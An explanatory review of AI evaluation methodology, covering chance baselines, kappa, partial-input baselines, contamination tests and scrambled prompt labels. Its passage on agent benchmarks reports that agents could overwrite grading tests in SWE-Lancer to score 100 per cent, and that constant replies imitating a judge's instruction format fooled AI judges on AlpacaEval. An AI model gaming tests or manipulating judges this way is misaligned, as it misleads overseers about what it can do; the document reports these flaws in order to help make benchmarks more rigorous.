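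*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a model that contains no information about language. The model gives similar activations to moments close together in a passage and unrelated activations to different passages. When the data were divided randomly, it beat GPT2-XL in both experiments on passages and accounted for 82 and 63 per cent of the variation that GPT2-XL explained.

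In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), the same group extended the work to many more models. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the time-only model scored zero, as it must, and GPT2-XL still scored above zero. But the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed on the passages, with the middle layers going from worst to best. Among models that take context into account, the link between brain scores and next-word prediction was no longer significant in any of the three data sets.

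In this case the shuffling causes the problem, because dividing the data at random lets information leak from the training set to the test set. Unlike a permutation test, it leaves every link in place. An ordinary permutation test wouldn't reveal the leak, because shuffling the recordings one at a time would destroy their autocorrelation. The time-only model would then outperform the shuffled versions too and get a low p-value.

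A brain score can still have a simple explanation even when whole passages are held out. Feghhi and colleagues therefore added features to the regression one group at a time. The table shows the share of variation in held-out brain activity that each set of features explained.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 1.3% | 3.1% |
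| The same, plus word meanings without context | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| The same, plus word senses and syntax | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| All of these, plus GPT2-XL | 3.2% | 4.5% |

In the second experiment, length, position and a fixed vector for each word did better than GPT2-XL. Across all three data sets, Hadidi and colleagues found that similar simple features accounted for more than 80 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained.

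They also accounted for nearly everything that an untrained GPT2-XL explained. Even with random weights, GPT2-XL marks each word's position, so adding up the activations over a sentence reveals how long it is, which is enough to explain the model's score. Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested instead that untrained models do well because the transformer architecture is itself somewhat brain-like.

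However, removing everything that position predicts may also remove some of the signal from real language processing. In one dataset, activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as its meaning builds up.

Width can also affect the score, because a larger model gives the regression more features. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) found that model size doesn't reliably predict brain alignment once the number of features is held constant.

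These findings don't show that brain scores are worthless in general. Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who reviewed an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper in *Open reviews* (2025), agreed that dividing the data at random was a mistake but warned against blaming the whole field. The three data sets have only five to ten participants each, and two use short, simple texts. Hadidi and colleagues checked 28 studies that used other data sets and found only one that had divided its data at random. Some of those larger studies, including one that scanned about 100 people, found that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better.

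## What score counts as chance on an AI benchmark?

A benchmark's chance score depends on how the guesses are made. If each question has four options and every option is equally likely to be picked, guessing gets 25 per cent on average. Evaluators also compare a model's score with that of the majority baseline, which always gives the most common correct answer, and with the score the model's own answers get when shuffled across the questions.

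*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports all three chance levels for a benchmark in which models name a speaker's emotion. The table gives the figures, in per cent, for Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Input | Uniform guessing | Own answers shuffled | Commonest answer | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with neutral wording | 12.5 | 96.6 | 100 | 96.6 |
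| Recordings with neutral wording | 12.5 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 34.9 |
| Recordings of sarcasm | 10.0 | 22.5 | 39.0 | 36.9 |
| Laughs, sighs and similar sounds | 12.5 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 15.7 |

For the transcripts, the correct answer is always "neutral". The model gave that answer 96.6 per cent of the time, so it scores 96.6 per cent however the answers are shuffled. Shuffling is informative only if the correct answers vary. Here, even a model that understood every sentence perfectly would get the same score after shuffling, so the comparison gives no evidence about whether this model understood them.

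On laughs and sighs, the model scored less than half what it would have by always giving the most common answer. But it beat its own shuffled answers by 6.4 points, which is too much to be luck if the 975 recordings are independent, so it does seem to pick up something from them. Chen and colleagues say that performance on these sounds "approaches chance", which fits the comparison with uniform guessing better than the one with shuffled answers.

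The majority baseline is useful for deciding whether to use a system, because giving the same answer every time requires no system. The shuffle baseline helps show whether a model's answers depend on the input at all, and its chance level varies from model to model.

A model can also beat uniform guessing just by favouring one answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the small model Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8 per cent by nearly always answering "yes". On questions without a negation, it correctly judged 99.7 per cent of the valid inferences and 3 per cent of the invalid ones.

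On some tests, it isn't clear what random guessing means. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) includes questions about malware that count as right only if the model selects every correct option and no others. With nine options, a guesser who randomly picks how many to select and then which ones gets 0.63 per cent of the questions right. A guesser who always selects exactly one option gets 4.3 per cent, because 39 per cent of the questions have a single correct option. A guesser who picks at random from all 511 possible selections gets 0.2 per cent.

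### Cohen's kappa

Shuffling a model's answers gives the same chance level as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement from 1960. If the model gives answer i in a share p_i of its responses, and i is correct for a share q_i of the questions, the expected accuracy after a shuffle, e, follows the same formula as for a probe tested on random labels. Kappa then compares e with the real accuracy a:

e = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

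κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is 0 for a model that scores the same as its shuffled answers do on average, and 1 for a model that is always right. The model that was right 76 times out of 100, when shuffling gave an average of 74, has a kappa of 0.02/0.26, or about 0.08. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that weather forecasters call the same quantity the Heidke skill score.

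*None of the Others* (2025) calculates kappa using uniform guessing as the chance level instead, which would give the same model (0.76 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.52. This version is useful for comparing three-option tests with four-option tests, which was the paper's purpose, but it ignores base rates.

Kappa can rank systems differently from accuracy. The program that always says "yes" gets 80 of the 100 questions right but has a kappa of 0. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) reports similar conflicts in a re-evaluation of Tabula-8B, a language model trained to predict values in tables, on 165 data sets.

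| Data set | Accuracy | Commonest answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke prediction | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0.000 |
| Space missions | 90.4% | 90.3% | 0.242 |
| Uber trips | 84.5% | 93.2% | 0.167 |

On 65 of the data sets, Tabula-8B did no better than the majority baseline. Gorla and Puduppully take results like these three to mean that it learned little beyond predicting the most common class. That fits the stroke data, but on the Uber data a model that always predicted the most common class would have scored 93.2 per cent, with a kappa of zero. Tabula-8B could apparently tell the classes apart partly, but it predicted the rarer ones too often. Kappa was negative on only 12 data sets, so on most of the 65 the model did at least as well as its own shuffled answers.

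The model's overall accuracy of 63.4 per cent also hid where it did well, because it averaged over tasks with different chance levels. The median gain over the majority baseline was 2.5 points on tasks with two classes and −0.3 on tasks with several categories, but 32.6 on tasks that involved predicting which quarter of the range a number fell in. Some of the highest scores came from data sets whose test examples were also in the training data, which comparing scores with chance cannot detect.

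### Shuffling probability forecasts

The same idea works for models that give probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Writing averages with a bar,

Brier = mean(f²) + mean(y²) − 2 mean(fy)

expected Brier after shuffling − Brier = 2 [mean(fy) − f̄ ȳ] = 2 Cov(f, y)

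The second line follows because shuffling the forecasts across questions leaves mean(f²) and mean(y²) unchanged, while mean(fy) averages f̄ ȳ over all shuffles. The shuffled forecasts have the same average and spread as the real ones, so the expected rise depends only on whether higher forecasts went to the events that happened. With yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0, the rise is the numerator of kappa (0.02 in the 76-out-of-100 example).

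Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster labels 40 of the events as likely, and 24 of those happen, along with 6 of the other 60. The table compares ways of turning that knowledge into probabilities, with a constant forecast in the first row.

| Forecast for the 40 / the 60 | Brier score | Expected after shuffling | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 60% / 10% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
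| 80% / 30% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Making every forecast 20 points too high worsens the Brier score but doesn't change the rise, so the shuffle separates the ability to tell cases apart from an overall bias. But exaggeration also increases the rise. The forecaster who says 100 or 0 per cent knows no more than the one who says 60 or 10, yet their rise is twice as large and their Brier score is worse than the constant forecast's. A large rise is therefore evidence that a forecaster can tell cases apart, but not that the probabilities are accurate. The permutation p-value is the same in the last three rows because exaggerating or adding a constant doesn't change which shuffles score better than the real forecasts.

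An analyst has to score each shuffle separately and then average the scores. Averaging the forecasts first would bring every forecast in the second row close to 30 per cent, and the "shuffled" score would be about 0.21 instead of 0.27. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) corrected this kind of mistake in its own analysis, where averaging the predictions from 20 shuffles had made the control look better than it should.

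### The best of many prompts

A chance level for one attempt is too low when researchers try many prompts and report the best. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, proposed comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k questions right, then

P(best of t guessers gets at most k right) = F(k)^t

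With 100 two-choice questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the average falls to about 52.4 per cent, because luck matters less in a longer test. The formula also gives a p-value. A single prompt chosen in advance would get 60 or more out of 100 by luck about 3 per cent of the time, but the best of ten prompts would reach that score 25 per cent of the time.

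Yauney and Mimno tested six language models with about 7 billion parameters each on 16 tasks, using prompts with one, two or four worked examples. They usually tried 200 choices of examples for each combination of model, task and number of examples. The best prompt beat uniform guessing in 255 of 288 experiments but beat the maximum random baseline in only 199. Five tasks accounted for 51 of the 56 apparent successes (22 per cent) that did not beat the maximum random baseline.

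These were small models, which the researchers had compressed to make the tasks harder, and no task had more than 200 questions. Published results for stronger models showed smaller losses, of 3.3 and 6.0 per cent in two sets of experiments with ten prompts each, and 9.8 per cent in a study that tried 320 prompt formats on tasks with 1,000 questions.

Yauney and Mimno also tested how well each baseline predicts whether the best prompt will beat chance on held-out questions. The maximum random baseline gave fewer false positives than uniform guessing, but its predictions were correct slightly less often overall (79 against 82 per cent).

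The maximum random baseline can be too strict because it treats the prompts as independent. Different prompts for one model tend to produce similar answers, so trying 200 prompts gives fewer chances of a lucky high score than trying 200 independent guessers. It can also be too lenient, since it assumes uniform guessing. If 80 per cent of the correct answers are "yes", a prompt that makes the model say "yes" every time easily beats the baseline.

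The max-statistic procedure from brain imaging, with prompts in place of voxels, would fix both problems. It shuffles the answer key and leaves the model's answers under each prompt unchanged, so the evaluator doesn't have to run the model again.

More recent work on prompt selection estimates performance on new questions instead of testing whether the best prompt beats guessing. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeatedly split a set of fresh questions in two, use one part to weight the shortlisted prompts, and score the prompts on the other. In their main experiments, a prompt with 80 per cent accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 70 per cent, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlisted prompts' scores. It would fall below the best prompt's score even if luck had played no part in the selection.

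### When the correct answer moves

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA, a benchmark on which no model should beat 25 per cent. Each of its 1,000 questions consists of random words, with four random options, one of which they labelled correct at random. Yet GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4 per cent, and the lowest-scoring of the 13 models averaged 40.3 per cent.

The models got these scores when the researchers moved the correct answer to the same position in every question, including the five worked examples in the prompt. If the answer to all five examples is C, a model can get every question right by continuing to answer C. The majority baseline is then 100 per cent rather than 25, and shuffling the correct answers among the questions doesn't change the model's score.

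These results are strong evidence that models copy patterns from the examples, but they aren't evidence that models prefer a particular position. A model that always chose A would score 100 per cent when the answer was A and zero otherwise, an average of 25 per cent over the four positions.

The paper is inconsistent about scores without this pattern. Its text reports around 25 per cent for all the models with the original random order, but its detailed results list between 34.4 and 99.4 per cent for that order. The averages in those results match the listed scores only if each model had four runs, one for each position, so the "original" column is probably one of the moved orders.

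Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer. GPT-OSS-20B's average fell to 54.0 per cent and Gemma 3 27B's fell from 44.4 to 26.8. This change makes the pattern harder to copy, although some models still copy it.

Moving the answers also changes scores on real benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all 13 models did better on average when the researchers moved the correct answers in both the examples and the questions. Nemotron 3 Nano scored 63.9 per cent with the original order and up to 94.4 per cent with the answers moved. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the researchers left the examples unchanged, and scores still varied by 3 to 12 points across the answer orders, though luck alone could produce a spread of up to about 5 points on a test of that size.

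On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, seven of the 13 models scored highest with the options in their original order. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to reliance on position, but a model that preferred one position should have done better when the correct answer was always in that position. The models may instead have seen the questions with the options in their original order during training.

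An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by putting the correct answer in a random position for each question, independently of the examples. Any strategy that ignores the content of the options then scores, on average, one divided by the number of options, whichever positions the model prefers. The chance levels for uniform guessing, constant answers and shuffled answers are then the same, apart from small differences due to luck. Fisher's experimenter presented the cups of tea in random order for the same reason.

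The order of answers also affects AI judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had four language models choose between two answers and showed them each pair in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. If two systems are equally good, the one whose answer always comes first should therefore win about 54 per cent of the time. The right chance level is 50 per cent only if the evaluator puts each system's answer first equally often.

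### How often do papers check?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Anand audited more recent papers that use AI judges. Of 227 that compared systems, 45.8 per cent reported some measure of uncertainty, though other estimates in the audit put this share as high as 67 per cent. Only 15.9 per cent controlled the order of the answers, and 19.8 per cent reported whether they had repeated the evaluation.

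The omission matters because many claimed improvements are small. Anand found 17 papers that reported a gain on MT-Bench, a popular benchmark scored by judges. The median gain was 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The smallest difference the benchmark could reliably detect was 0.54 points, and none of the 17 gains reached it. However, this threshold counts disagreement between judges as noise, so a paper's smaller gain could still be a real difference in how that paper's judge scores answers.

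There is less evidence on how often papers report a chance baseline. Gorla and Puduppully checked five papers on language models for tables and found that none gave a majority baseline or a chance-corrected score such as kappa. Information about how results were selected is also scarce. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 papers from a 2023 conference that studied prompts with worked examples. Three explicitly reported the best result from several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of attempts. A reader needs that number to work out how well the best of that many random guessers would have done.

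## Can a system score well without doing the task?

Even when the chance level is calculated correctly, beating it is weak evidence of skill if the test items give away their answers, for instance because the right option is usually the longest. A partial-input baseline checks for such giveaways by measuring how well a system scores when it sees only part of each item, such as the answer options without the question.

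The idea became prominent in 2018 through research on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in some of the main data sets. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The hypothesis that follows from the premise drops details (there are at least three people), the neutral one adds a purpose (she is supporting her family), and the contradiction adds "not" (she is not taking money).

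A classifier can learn these habits. The paper's classifier was trained on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses, and it performed well without seeing any premises. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argued that a worthwhile test of inference should depend on both sentences.

### Answer options without the question

*HellaSwag* (2019) introduced a test of common sense in which a model picks the best of four endings for a short description of an everyday activity. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and other models filtered out the ones that machines could easily spot.

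Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, ran ten newer models on HellaSwag with the description removed, and again with "Lorem ipsum" filler text in its place. Without the description, about 68 per cent of the models' answers stayed the same. All ten models got the same 18 per cent of the questions right.

The 68 per cent figure needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Qwen 2.5 32B was right 84 per cent of the time with the description and 62 per cent without it, and it gave the same answer both times on 71 per cent of the questions. Two unrelated sets of answers with those accuracies would agree on about 54 per cent of the questions. Even a model that reads the description carefully will keep its answer when the endings alone already point to the right one. The agreement therefore doesn't show that models ignore the description,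 although Chizhov and colleagues suggest it does. Their better evidence is the model's 62 per cent accuracy without the description, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

The wrong endings seem to be the main problem. An AI annotator found at least one utterly implausible wrong ending in 85.1 per cent of questions. One such ending advises choosing a car seat made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". The annotator also found language errors in 68.6 per cent of the sets of wrong endings and 24.1 per cent of the right endings. Part of that gap arises because each set contains three endings. If each had an independent 24.1 per cent chance of containing an error, 56 per cent of the sets would contain at least one.

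Winogrande, another test of common sense, was harder to answer without the question. Its two options are single words, and Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8 per cent, about chance, without the question. But it scored only 58.9 per cent with the question, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose.

Revising a benchmark can introduce new flaws. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to audit 12 benchmarks and some revised versions. They found shortcuts in 31 per cent of questions in HellaSwag and 34 per cent in GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test, added options written by language models that were meant to be wrong, but the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10 to 22 per cent. In one question, the right answer is "zero" and a supposedly wrong option is "does not change".

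*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes removing the answer options. The model being tested writes its own answer, and another model checks whether it matches a reference answer. Grading this way changed the rankings of several models and agreed with human graders better than multiple choice did.

### Is success without the question cheating?

A model that scores well without seeing the question may still be using the skill the test is meant to measure. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7 per cent on school science questions. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering.

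Some of the models' reasoning was shallow. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model correctly picked the engine because the rest belong in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the engine, it wrongly picked the bottle. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the question. A model's guess at the question matched the real one 83 per cent of the time when it then chose the right option, and 9 per cent of the time when it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, though the reasoning here passed three standard checks.

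*BenchMarker* therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone but can't reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of questions counted as having shortcuts from 83 to 6 per cent. The rule probably excludes too many questions, because a model that had memorised the benchmark could also reconstruct them, and the same audit found 47 per cent of TruthfulQA online.

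Removing the questions with shortcuts didn't change the ranking of ten models. Removing questions with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of questions at random did.

A second objection is that a model that sees the whole item may not use the shortcut, even if one exists. The two scores give only a lower limit on how often the rest of the item matters. When Qwen's accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent, the description must have changed the outcome for at least 22 per cent of the questions. The model may also have used the description on the other questions, where it led to the same answer as the shortcut.

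Researchers can test whether a model relies on the shortcut by editing the rest of the item so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the premise is changed so that the woman is giving her bamboo sticks away, the hypothesis that she is not taking money for them becomes true, although it still contains "not". *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) made edits like this to examples that a hypothesis-only model had got right. Models trained on whole items could still use the premise to override the shortcut.

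That study used one kind of model and two data sets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and data. A high partial-input score is therefore a good reason to distrust a benchmark, but showing whether a particular model relies on the shortcut requires an edited test.

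### Questions about missing images

Removing the image gives a similar baseline for visual questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average, often describing images they had not been given.

The ratio overstates what the models can work out from the text because it doesn't account for guessing. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. If a model gets 80 per cent with the scans, random guessing would still get 50 per cent, which is 63 per cent of the model's accuracy.

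Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. This shows that a system can top the benchmark without access to any X-rays, though it isn't a fair comparison of skill, because the model had been trained on the benchmark's own style of question.

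A model can answer without the image because it knows the subject or because the benchmark's answers follow a pattern. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate these causes in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* by training a text-only model on the test questions, with five-fold cross-validation. Any improvement over the model's score before this training comes from patterns in the test.

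| Score without images (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial reasoning in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (basic vision) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". MMMU shows no such learnable patterns, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3 per cent of its multiple-choice questions without the image, so it probably relied on prior knowledge. An ordinary test without images would not have revealed the problem with VSI-Bench, because the untrained model scored about the same on VSI-Bench as on MMStar.

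The wording of the prompt also affects the score. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Other models decline to answer. In the MMStar audit by Degtiarev and colleagues, gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5 per cent of the questions when the images were removed. A low score without images therefore doesn't prove that the questions need them, because it can reflect caution.

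### Removing the bad questions

Asadi and colleagues' fix, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the models being compared gets right without its image. With three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Some of the loss is due to lucky guesses. On questions with five options, like those in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, at least one of three models guessing independently at random will be right 49 per cent of the time, so the filter would discard about half the questions even if every one needed its image.

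The filter also keeps only questions on which every model's text-based answer was wrong, so a model that falls back on the text will usually fail. GPT-5.1's score on a microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, which is below chance even for questions with six options. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute and use them only to compare the three models. Even that comparison is uncertain, because on the two benchmarks where the ranking changed, the new order depended on leads of about five and ten questions.

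To repair VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues removed 54 per cent of its questions, targeting those with predictable answers. For a model trained on similar questions, this raised the advantage of seeing the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. They also removed the same number of questions at random, which makes this a better test, and the advantage stayed at 12.4 points on average.

Requiring several models to agree reduces the number of questions removed because of lucky guesses. *ASTERISM* (2026) examined 32,688 questions that are supposed to require several images. Its first filter removed a question only if four models all answered it correctly from one image, whatever the order of the options. This removed only 545 questions. Further filtering and an audit by two stronger models brought the total to 21.2 per cent answerable from one image and 3.0 per cent answerable from the question alone.

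Partial-input baselines can also reveal flaws in tests of whether a model knows when to abstain. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained probes to detect unanswerable visual questions from the question text alone. The probes achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on one part of an existing benchmark, because the benchmark's designers had made questions unanswerable by removing options or using standard templates. On the paper's own benchmark, the AUROC was 0.48, about chance.

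Some benchmark designers now check from the start whether models can score well without doing the task. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish image benchmark, tests models once without the image and once without the question.

### Systems that do nothing

An evaluator can also score a system that ignores its input and always does the same thing. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer-service tasks, some of them deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes an impossible task by leaving the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing therefore passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent on the airline tasks.

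The GPT-4o agent may still have some skill. An agent that completes 30 per cent of the possible tasks and correctly leaves 43 per cent of the impossible ones alone would also score 35 per cent overall. The idle agent scores 0 per cent on the possible tasks and 100 per cent on the impossible ones, so reporting the two scores separately would make the difference obvious.

Zhu and colleagues found similar faults elsewhere. WebArena, a test of web browsing, used an AI judge that accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, agents could overwrite the tests that graded them and score 100 per cent without completing any task. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested or fail despite having it, and seven had unreliable grading.

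They turned these lessons into a checklist and used it to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One of the benchmark's checks had counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command never ran. The repairs removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

Constant replies can also get high scores from AI judges. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted the same irrelevant reply to all 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares each reply with one from a reference model. Its win rate, adjusted for length, was 86.5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified real model. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

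Constant replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval. The successful ones imitated the format of the judge's instructions, which made the judge misidentify what it was judging. Their success shows that a high win rate doesn't prove that answers are useful, but 86.5 per cent isn't the chance level for an honest model. Adjusting for length even raised the cheating reply's win rate, from 76.9 to 86.5 per cent.

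Shuffling replies among the instructions would easily catch a system that always gives the same reply, because its score wouldn't change. Varying the wording of the reply wouldn't do much to hide the trick, because the replies would still have nothing to do with the instructions. The shuffle would not expose a model that had memorised the right answers.

### Has the model seen the test?

Language models train on text from the internet, which includes many benchmarks. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) detects this contamination by shuffling the order of the questions in the benchmark file.

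A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the model trained on the file, it may have learned that question 2 follows question 1, which makes the published order more probable than other orders. If the model did not train on it and the questions are exchangeable, the published order is equivalent to another random order. The test statistic is the log-probability of the whole file. The p-value comes from the usual formula, where b is the number of shuffled orders that are at least as probable as the published one.

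A low p-value takes many shuffles, and each one requires running the model on the whole file. Oren and colleagues therefore also offer a faster version, which cuts the file into shards, usually 50, and computes for each shard

s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

A t-test then checks whether the average s is above zero. This version can give extremely small p-values from a few dozen shuffles, but it controls false positives only approximately and assumes that the questions are independent.

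To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included known test sets. Both versions of the test detected every set that appeared at least ten times. In one run, the sharded version gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a set of 1,000 questions repeated ten times. Neither version detected any of the three sets that appeared once. Detection became reliable at about four copies.

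Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions. The Bonferroni threshold for 32 comparisons is about 0.0016, so this result is only just significant, and they advise caution.

Exchangeability is the hardest requirement to check. If a file is numbered or sorted by topic, a model that has never seen it may still prefer the published order, because similar questions are together. Oren and colleagues checked for this by running their test on models that couldn't have seen the benchmarks, such as one trained only on biomedical papers. The test still flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 test files as contaminated. The researchers excluded those files but can't prove that the rest are exchangeable. They ask benchmark designers to guarantee exchangeability by shuffling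 their questions before publishing them, and to say that they have done so.

The test also needs access to the model's probabilities, and it detects only word-for-word copies in the published order. It can miss a model that trained on paraphrased questions, on the same questions in another order, or on the sources the designers took them from, so a high p-value doesn't rule out contamination.

Where the training data are public, researchers can search them directly. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) checks how many of a question's 50-character stretches appear in the data and labels the question "dirty" if at least 80 per cent do. This method doesn't assume exchangeability or require access to the model, but it can miss paraphrased questions.

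Finding a question online doesn't show that a model has memorised it. In the *BenchMarker* audit, ten models averaged 85 per cent on the MMLU questions found online and 75 per cent on the others, but 76 and 78 per cent on TruthfulQA. Questions that appear on study websites may also be easier.

Contamination may affect scores more than rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated its measure of contamination on 74 models trained on known amounts of leaked test data, some of it paraphrased, then applied it to 47 public models. Contamination raised most of the public models' scores by similar amounts, so it seldom changed their order. The rankings can therefore still help someone choose between models, even though the scores can overstate how capable a model is.

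A clean result can also go out of date, because a later web crawl may include the benchmark, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes "search-time contamination", in which an agent with web access finds the benchmark's questions and answers online during the test. Oren and colleagues' test can't detect this, because the model may never have trained on the file.

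## What does it show when scrambled examples or rewards still work?

Researchers can also scramble something they give a model, such as the examples in its prompt or the rewards in its training, rather than its finished answers. If the model still performs as well, it didn't need what the scrambling removed, at least in that setting.

Good performance with scrambled labels doesn't show that a model never uses correct ones. The model may rely on correct labels when it has them and fall back on prior knowledge when it doesn't.

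A score can also hold up because it was already low. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, asked GPT-5 mini to classify rows from 138 tabular data sets while they added increasing noise to the numbers. Accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of these data sets, though it fell on all four text data sets. They suggest that on the other tabular data sets the model may rely on shortcuts or memorised associations. However, accuracy without noise also tended to be lower on those data sets, so some scores may have been close to guessing from the start.

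### Random labels in a prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". This is called in-context learning. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the labels in such examples with random ones. Across 12 models, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The examples still helped, apparently because they showed which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to format an answer.

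Good performance with scrambled labels doesn't show that models learn nothing from labels, although many people took it that way. One model might ignore the labels and use what it already knows about reviews. Another might follow any consistent rule in the examples and use prior knowledge only if it finds none. Both would use prior knowledge when the labels are scrambled, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

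| Accuracy | Correct labels | Random labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the labels | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows a consistent rule | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Random labels contain no rule to learn, so both models rely on prior knowledge and score the same. Reversed labels contradict prior knowledge, so the two models score differently. Jerry Wei and colleagues tested reversed labels in 2023 and found that small models mostly kept to their prior knowledge, while large ones followed the reversed labels and scored well below 50 per cent against the original labels. Kang Min Yoo and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the effect of wrong labels on accuracy varied a lot between tasks and set-ups.

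Recent results are consistent with this. The models that answered nonsense questions by copying the position of the right answer were clearly using the labels in their examples. On ordinary tasks, though, correct examples may help so little that scrambling their labels can't lower the score much. Khomiakov and Frellsen found that 20 correct examples raised GPT-5 nano's average score on tables from 0.487 to just 0.515.

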